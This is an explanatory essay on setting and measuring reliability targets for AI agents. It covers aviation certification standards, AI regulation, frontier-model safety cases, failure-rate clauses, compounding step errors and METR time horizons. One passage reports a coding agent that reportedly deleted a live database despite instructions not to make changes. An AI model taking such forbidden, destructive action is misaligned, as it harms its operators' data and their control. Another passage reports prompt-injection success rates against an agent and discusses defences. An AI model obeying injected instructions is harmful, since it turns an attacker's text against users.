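Development assurance relies on people writing down what each part of a program should do. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace describe how this affects the usual checks.

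The first difficulty with machine learning is writing detailed requirements. An engineer can state exactly when thrust reversers should deploy, but nobody can state in terms of pixels what a runway looks like. A developer who wants a model to recognise runways therefore collects labelled pictures and uses them in place of a detailed requirement. The problem is worse for a language model, because its training examples include a large share of the public internet, which nobody wrote as a specification.

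Tracing then fails too. A large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Engineers can't identify the weights that make an agent check an order before issuing a refund, or show that no other weights make it skip the check.

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. In the reverser program, the mistake was on a particular line, and better coverage forced the testers to find it. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage, however many mistakes the network would make on other inputs.

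Some of the old methods still apply. A second person can check the data and the test results. The scaffold around a language model is ordinary software, so developers can write requirements for it and test it in the conventional way. These requirements and tests could cover the code that stops an agent from paying out more than $100, for example, but not the model's decision to pay $90 to the wrong person.

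EASA replaces the lost checks with "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the data represent them. The developer then documents the training, tests the model on separate data, and estimates how far its performance might drop on inputs that were not in its training data. Finally, the developer freezes the model and checks that the version on the aircraft behaves like the trained model.

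A company that builds an agent can rarely do all this. It usually rents the language model from a supplier, which chose the training data and may not disclose them. The supplier can't know the conditions in which each customer will use the model. Neither could write the complete argument alone, though together they might have the necessary information.

The method works better for small models with narrow tasks. Collins Aerospace developed a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complied with the existing rules. They deliberately chose an easy case, in which the software is at level D and the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

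### The state of the rules in late 2026

None of the main AI standards and rules sets a maximum failure rate for a model, but they differ in the kinds of model they cover.

In aviation, the most important document will probably be ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on it for years. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the document in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

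According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes only up to level C, which excludes software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Today's language models fall outside this scope because their developers train them largely on unlabelled text and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

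The slides also contain both sides of the old dispute about software. In one point, a deployed model is ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. In another, safety in machine learning means "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These views are hard to combine, because a model that misreads one picture in 1,000 isn't correct but may be good enough if the rest of the system can cope with the error.

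Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different concern from the FAA, which thinks the committee's draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This gives measurement a larger role than it has in DO-178C. But the applicant defines the requirements, and expected error does not measure how often the system fails dangerously.

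EASA is writing binding rules and non-binding guidance at the same time. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these specifications to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

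The guidance has moved faster. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which extends coverage to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that it includes large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. The draft covers only AI for specific jobs in defined contexts. An agent that only summarises maintenance records might therefore qualify, but a general-purpose agent probably wouldn't.

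Under the draft, EASA could also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. This is unusual because certification has traditionally considered only the harm from a failure, not the accidents that a system prevents. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that simply placing a human supervisor "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for evidence that the supervisor's role is realistic.

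Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes ways to use AI in safety functions and ways to use conventional safety functions to protect people from AI. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety methods can handle it. A large language model would most likely belong in the third class, for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

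ISO/IEC is developing a more formal successor, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI unless a passage states otherwise, so in principle it covers language models. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

NASA's guidance for its own software projects names language models and recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case, though it was written with self-driving vehicles in mind rather than language models. It lists what the argument has to address, but the developer must decide and defend what counts as safe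 enough.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't set those figures. A language-model agent falls under the article if a company uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing between job applicants, but not if it only books meeting rooms. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal partly to put the requirements for high-risk systems into aviation terms.

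A published accuracy figure is still useful, because customers can compare products and complain if one falls short. But accuracy counts all mistakes together. A recruitment agent with 98% accuracy might spread its mistakes evenly across applicants, or it might reject nearly every applicant with a foreign degree.

### Risk thresholds and safety cases for frontier models

Other proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The main worry is catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, discuss numerical limits on such risks. For example, a limit might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that costs more than a given amount.

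Like the aviation limits, this combines a severity with a probability. Koessler and colleagues consider it more principled than the usual approach of setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as guiding a novice through producing a dangerous virus, and requires stronger safeguards once the model can do it. But Koessler and colleagues think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

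This advice is sensible because the Concorde regulators could start from an accident record, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A developer can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a virus. To turn the result into a probability of a pandemic, the developer would also have to estimate how many people would try, how many would get the materials, and how many would have succeeded without the model. Two competent teams could easily reach answers that differ by a factor of 100.

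*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) extends this idea. A company would first decide how much risk it tolerates, preferably as a number, and then derive pairs of measurable limits from that decision. If a model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, its safeguards must score above a certain level on a test of their own. Engineers can check both scores directly, as they can check the failure rate of a pump. But no fault tree connects the scores to the tolerable risk, so deriving the limits still depends mostly on expert judgement.

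California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, but the law gives no probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as the California law defines them, along with "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. Deleting a small company's customer records would do real harm, but far too little to count as a catastrophe. Limits for frontier models therefore do little to help a firm decide how often its office agent may make a serious mistake.

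In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it now uses safety cases, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. A safety case can include a failure probability, as the one for Sizewell B did, but it doesn't have to. For example, a developer might argue that an agent can't leak customer records because it has no access to them. If the agent has no access and can't obtain it, this argument is stronger than a low leak rate in tests.

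A safety case also sets out its assumptions, so a critic can attack them one at a time. The main danger is that the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People writing a safety case for a new model have no such history to mislead them, but they may work for a company that is eager to release it.

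## What would a target for an agent have to specify?

None of the AI standards sets a failure rate, but there are sketches of what such a target might look like. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example for a system that answers customers' questions about disputed bills but can't change their accounts. A company would accept a specific version of the system for a specific population of customers only if it had 95% confidence that the chance of a serious failure in a conversation was below 2.5%.

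The example contains most of what a target needs, though its figures are invented and its 2.5% limit is loose. A company with 100,000 such conversations a year could have almost 2,500 serious failures and still meet the target.

A target's clauses fit under the three headings that Pan and colleagues use for any reliability claim: failure, envelope and evidence. The target has to define failure and give a severity class and a unit of exposure. It has to describe the envelope with an operational profile and an exact configuration. For evidence, it has to set a required level of confidence and a rule for when the claim ends.

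### What counts as a failure

Zhao counts three things as serious failures: giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is over when it is not. These definitions are workable because most questions about a bill have a correct answer. The definition of failure must also cover unsafe ways of getting a correct result, such as opening a colleague's private mailbox to find a meeting time.

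Open-ended work often has no agreed definition of failure. If someone tells an agent to "tidy up the shared drive", one colleague may be glad that the old drafts are gone, while another may have needed them. Similarly, Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if the agent reached it by invalid steps, but most customers would be happy with it.

The definition of success can greatly change the measured failure rate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read the transcripts and judged how each session ended. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 77% of sessions at least partly succeeded, which gives a failure rate of 23%. Under a stricter standard that also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, only 15% succeeded, which gives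 a failure rate of 85%.

A target also has to specify who judges the agent. Human reviewers disagree with each other, and Zhao notes that models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. When the target is strict, even a good judge's errors can outnumber the agent's failures. If an agent fails in 0.1% of conversations and the judge wrongly objects to 1% of the good ones, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

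A target has to address the severity of failures separately from their frequency. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. By this measure, an agent that wastes $10 in one run out of 100 is as risky as an agent that destroys a $1 million database in one run out of ten million, because both lose 10 cents per run on average. Few companies would treat them alike. Pan and colleagues also expect most agent failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, so the average depends on events that may never happen in a test. Setting a separate limit for each severity class, as aviation does, prevents a low average from hiding the risk of a rare disaster.

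### Does handing over count as success?

A target that limits harm should count abstaining as a success if the agent had good reason to stop and has not left a job half done. Zhao's target also has to state whether handing a case to a person is an acceptable outcome.

But an agent that handed over every request would meet any limit on harm, so the target also needs a limit on unnecessary handovers. Somebody then has to decide which handovers were unnecessary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives an agent credit for making no tool call when the task didn't need one. That benchmark has an answer for every task. A company with a live agent has no such list, so it would have to review a sample of handovers.

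A target for correct answers alone creates the opposite problem, because a model can score better on it while becoming more dangerous to anyone who trusts it. Zhao cites a study of three families of language models, in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

### Per hour, per task or per action?

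Aviation's limit for a hazardous failure condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Suppose a company wants the same limit for an agent that takes 600 actions an hour. If every action carries the same risk, the limit per action is

10⁻⁷ ÷ 600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one failure in six billion actions.

Six hundred actions an hour is a realistic pace. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and Anthropic later counted an average of about ten actions per prompt. Together these figures suggest about 800 actions an hour while the agent is working, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average.

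The same limit looks very different in other units.

| Unit of exposure | Equivalent limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of work | 10⁻⁷ | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Task of 100 actions | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | Tasks vary greatly in length |
| Action | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Most actions are harmless |
| Tool call, at two per action | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Developers can bundle several calls into one |

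Hours are a poor unit for agent reliability targets. If a new model works twice as fast and fails on the same fraction of tasks, its hourly failure rate doubles although no customer is worse off. A company can also run 1,000 copies at once. If each copy has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the company should expect a failure about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months.

Another option is to count only actions that can do lasting damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, the agent in the example takes about five irreversible actions an hour, and the limit for each is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This count is probably a better guide to danger than a count of all actions, but it requires an agreed list of irreversible actions. Anthropic relied on Claude's judgement for its estimate.

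The task is usually the best unit for a narrow agent's reliability target, because customers care whether their request goes wrong, not how many steps it took.

### Incident counts are not rates

Whatever unit a target uses, somebody has to count it. Pan and colleagues show why with data on self-driving cars that companies tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report how far the cars drove and how often they left autonomous mode. Waymo's cars left it 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so they left autonomous mode 0.083 times per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's left it 0.593 times, about seven times as often.

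Pan and colleagues found no comparable field record for agents. A model's supplier sees many requests but not whole tasks. Anthropic studied almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. It also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a person checked the result afterwards. The company that runs an agent could count its tasks, but has little reason to publish the number. Lassiter and Bent point out that "agent" has no standard definition, so two companies might not count the same systems.

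Public collections of incidents therefore can't supply a failure rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells security products for agents, gathered 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities in *The Agent Incident Registry*. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm.

The share of records that involve harm, about a quarter, is not an estimate of how many agent failures or agents do harm, because it depends on who publishes. It rises to 31% without the records from one security-research site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on simple assistants, but most of the records on assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness before it hurt anyone. A registry like this is more useful for defining failure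 than for estimating how often failures do harm, because it lists things that have already gone wrong.

### The envelope and the mix of requests

A refund agent's operating envelope might be requests in English about orders of up to $500. Its operational profile might be 60% late parcels, 30% damaged goods and 10% everything else. Pan and colleagues also want the envelope to state the intended users, what the agent can assume about its tools, and how far conditions may drift.

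The profile has to include variation in wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A company that tests only one tidy version of each request may learn little about how the agent handles real customers. It needs to know which versions customers write, and in what proportions.

Zhao's main argument is that the same system can have a different failure rate for each user, because users ask for different things. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on earlier measurements. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave four models two coding tests and two reading tests, with every question in a fresh session. They then varied the assumed mix of reading questions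 to see how much the estimated reliability changed.

GPT-4o scored 90.9% on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on harder multiple-choice questions. It would fail about 13% of the time for a user who asked nine easy questions for every hard one, and about 41% of the time for a user who asked nine hard questions for every easy one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate for the same two users would be about 11% and 15%. A single published failure rate would be roughly right for every user of Sonnet 4.5 but badly wrong for many users of GPT-4o.

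These mixes were hypothetical, and the models only answered separate questions. With agents, the user also steers the work. In Anthropic's coding study, 28% to 33% of sessions met the strict standard of success when the user seemed at least moderately expert, about twice the share for novices. The comparison accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. A target for a coding agent would therefore have to specify who is giving the instructions.

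### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An operational profile assumes that inputs arrive with some stable frequency, and attackers break this assumption. Suppose one odd phrase makes a refund agent pay anybody who types it. If ordinary customers use the phrase in one request out of ten million, it adds 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate. If somebody posts it on a forum, it might turn up in one request out of 100 the next day and add 100,000 times as much to the failure rate, even though the agent hasn't changed.

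Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, show how unstable these rates are. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported February 2026 results in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so no single probability per attempt fits both figures, even within one setting.

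Failed attacks don't establish a low rate either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail, and advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Zhao proposes leaving adaptive attackers out of the reliability claim and making a separate security argument about them. This seems right, and it still leaves many incidents to count. In the registry, 92 of the 487 records involved no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. For attacks, a target can limit what the agent can do instead of how often it fails. For example, the payment system might send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, whatever the agent requests.

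### Configuration, confidence and expiry

The configuration clause has to name more than the model. Zhao includes the prompt, the settings for random sampling, the documents the system can retrieve, the filters, and the rules that route requests between models. The clause should also list an agent's tools and permissions. An agent that keeps notes between tasks changes its own configuration as it works, so the company has to either clear the notes after each task or test how they affect later ones.

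The confidence clause sets how strong the evidence must be. In Zhao's example, tests might produce an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, under the limit of 2.5%. But if the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, the company should not accept the system yet. The true probability may well be below the limit, and more tests might show that, but they would not correct a biased judge or an unrepresentative mix of requests.

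Finally, the claim needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. Zhao's list includes changes to the service, its users, the mix of requests, and the rules or people used to judge failure. A new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the system stays the same.

### "No worse than a competent person"

All the limits so far are absolute. A relative target compares the agent with the people who do the work now, much as the Concorde regulators started from the accident rate of existing aircraft. This is probably what most people mean by a "good enough" agent.

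Agents and people are hard to compare fairly, mainly because they often handle different cases. Suppose a company's clerks make mistakes in 1% of refunds overall, but in only 0.2% of the easy ones. The agent hands the hard cases to the clerks and makes mistakes in 0.5% of the easy ones. Its error rate looks better because it is half the clerks' overall rate, but it is 2.5 times their rate on easy cases.

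The agent and the person it is compared with also need the same definition of failure and a judge who doesn't know which of them did the work. The company has to look equally hard for mistakes by either one, because it may log everything the agent does but hear about a clerk's mistake only when a customer complains. It must also say what it means by a competent person, since a new employee working alone is a much easier standard to meet than an experienced one with a supervisor.

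An agent may still pose more risk than a person with the same failure rate. A clerk who misreads the refund policy gets only their own cases wrong, but an agent that misreads it can get every similar case wrong on the same day. An agent may also be so cheap that the company uses it for ten times as much work, which would produce ten times as many failures at the same failure rate.

A relative target is most useful for choosing a number. The company can measure its clerks fairly, decide whether their record is good enough, and then write the result as an absolute limit. This doesn't work for jobs that nobody did before, such as reading every contract in a company's archive overnight.

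### A complete target for a refund agent

Suppose a shop receives 200,000 refund requests a year and will tolerate 20 serious mistakes. That gives a limit of one serious mistake per 10,000 requests. The figures below are also invented.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Failure and severity | A serious failure is a payment at least $50 above what the written policy allows, disclosure of another customer's details, or a report of a refund that the agent has not made. Any other breach of the policy is minor. |
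| Limits | Serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, and minor failures in fewer than 1 in 100. |
| Handover | A handover is a success if the agent has paid nothing and told the customer what happens next. The agent hands over at most 15% of requests within the envelope. |
| Unit of exposure | One request, from the first message to a payment, a refusal, a handover or 24 hours of silence. |
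| Envelope | Requests in English, about orders of up to $500 from the past 90 days, while the order database is working. The agent hands over everything else, and any payment outside the envelope is a serious failure. |
| Operational profile | The mix of requests and wordings in the shop's records for the past 12 months. |
| Attackers | The limits cover ordinary customers. The payment system pays only the original card, and never more than the order cost. |
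| Configuration | The listed versions of the model, prompt, tools, policy and payment software. The agent keeps no memory between requests. |
| Judge | Two trained reviewers who apply written rules, with a third to settle disagreements. |
| Confidence | 95% that each failure rate is below its limit. |
| End of the claim | Six months, or sooner if the shop changes the configuration, sells a new kind of product or finds five serious failures in a month. |

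The shop can fill in every clause from its written policy and past records. The trigger of five failures is about three times the number the limit allows per month, so chance alone would rarely set it off. The operational profile is probably the weakest clause, because the records come from conversations with clerks, and customers may write differently or make doubtful requests more often once they know they are dealing with a machine.

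### The same clauses for a general assistant

Some clauses are still easy to write for an office assistant that can use a company's email, files, calendar and web browser, and does whatever its users ask. The company can demand 95% confidence, set an expiry date, and count tool calls. It can define severity by the money lost or the number of people harmed. It can also record the versions of the model and the scaffold, though not those of the websites the agent will visit.

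The target can't define failure, because failure depends on what each user wanted, and users often don't say. An envelope of "any lawful office task" excludes almost nothing that could go wrong. The target can't specify the operational profile either, because nobody can list the tasks in advance. The clause on attackers is also much harder to write, because anyone can email the assistant, and no simple rule like "pay only the original card" covers everything it can do.

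Without these clauses, two honest assessors could test the same assistant against a target of "fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks" and reach opposite conclusions. Zhao leaves a full reliability framework for agents to future research.

The company could write a narrower target for events that count as failures in any task. Kumar and colleagues record a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A target might allow fewer than one forbidden deletion in ten million tool calls. Such a target specifies a clear failure, a severity and a unit, much like a target for a single failure condition in aviation. But it lacks an operational profile, so an assistant that mostly drafts letters could meet the limit for years, then exceed it within a week of moving to the team that maintains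 the databases.

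## How do errors compound over a task with many steps?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a task of 100 steps. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chances multiply. With *e* as the chance of an error at each step and *n* as the number of steps,

probability of success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate per step of

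0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999,

or one error in 10,000 steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* × *e*, the number of steps times the error rate per step. If a refund agent takes ten steps per request, a limit of one serious mistake in 10,000 requests therefore allows about one in 100,000 steps.

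The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that the agent never repairs a mistake, and that errors at different steps are independent, but none of these assumptions holds in real tasks.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Suppose 99 of the 100 steps each succeed 99.99% of the time, but one step, such as working out which customer an ambiguous email refers to, succeeds only 70% of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 69% of the time. Applying the formula to the average success rate per step, 99.69%, gives 73%. That is fairly close, but the average doesn't show which step causes most of the failures. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would add less than one percentage point to the task's success rate, while making the hard step as reliable as the others would raise it to 99%.

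Agents can also notice mistakes and undo them. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, its effective error rate per step is *e*(1 − *r*). An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs nine out of ten errors finishes 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it finishes 99%. For finishing the task, repairing errors is as good as not making them, but it may not be as good for safety. An agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong address can still send them to the right one, but this doesn't undo the leak.

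Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs and then gets every step wrong, but makes no errors in its other runs. Its success rate per step is 99%, and it also finishes 99% of its tasks, however many steps they have. So for a given error rate per step, clustering increases the share of runs with no errors. If one error makes the next more likely, this only affects the success rate in tasks that can still succeed after the first error. In those tasks it can lower the rate a lot, because a confused agent is less likely to correct its mistakes.

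Some of these corrections raise the predicted success rate and others lower it, so researchers have to measure success on long tasks directly rather than predict it from the single-step error rate alone.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, because people and agents may divide the same task into different steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

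METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions, it then fits a logistic curve to the results:

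*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

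METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that the leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that this length doubled every seven months and that the best model could finish tasks that take a person just under an hour.

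Models did much worse on the open-ended work in the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, mostly in software, and not to office work in general.

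### How precise are the horizons?

In a METR (2026) post on the limitations of these horizons, one of the original work's main authors thinks that many readers overstate their precision. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long, and the agent passed many of them.

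The estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, some of them public. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven hours, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that a typical person's time on a task can easily overstate or understate the task's true length by a factor of two or three.

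The shape of the logistic curve can also lower an agent's estimated horizon when the agent improves. METR calculated that Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve fall more gradually, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

In May 2026 METR began warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The November suite has longer tasks, which should help, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

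### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for METR's first results. It uses the hazard rate from survival statistics, which is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given success so far. (It has nothing to do with hazards in the safety sense.) Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. This gives the compounding formula again, with minutes instead of steps:

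*p*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

The 50% horizon *h* then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any success rate *p* is

*h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5),

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a 69th. After that, each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter.

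The best agent in the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord judged that the model fitted the agents about as well overall as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter.

A constant hazard rate didn't fit people as well. About half of the human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so it would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But the human data also mixed people of different abilities, and the strongest would make up more and more of the successes as tasks got longer.

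### Declining hazard rates

The constant rate lasted less than a year as the leading explanation. In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data:

*p*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ).

In this formula, *s* sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. In February, Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all, and that their hazard rates decline during a task.

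A declining hazard rate helps on very long tasks, because an agent that has survived the first few hours would have a better chance of surviving the next few. But for a given 50% horizon, it also means that more of the risk comes at the beginning. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches a 1% chance of failure after 14 minutes of human time if its hazard rate is constant, but after only 50 seconds if κ is 0.6.

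### From 50% to 99%

A company that wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time would like to know the agent's 99% horizon, but the estimate depends mostly on which curve the company chooses. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR trusted before its November update.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, slope 1 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
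| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The curves agree at 50% by construction and are within a factor of about three at 80%. At 99%, the longest estimate is about 30 times the shortest. Starting from a 40-hour working week would multiply every horizon by two and a half without changing the ratios between the estimates.

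The 0.6 seconds in the bottom row is too short to be a sensible task length, which suggests that the curve no longer describes real tasks at that point. METR also tried a curve with a reliability ceiling, on which even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. With a slope of 1, the ceiling halves the 99% horizon to about five minutes. There is no 99.9% horizon, because the agent's success rate never exceeds 99.5%.

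METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says that measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. The results would also depend much more on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. If one task in 50 has a broken scoring program that rejects correct answers, no agent can reach 99%.

The estimates of 10 and 14 minutes are also uncertain because difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on 10-minute tasks should therefore succeed almost as often on 30-minute ones, and a tiny change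 in its success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of the 2-to-30-minute range to the other.

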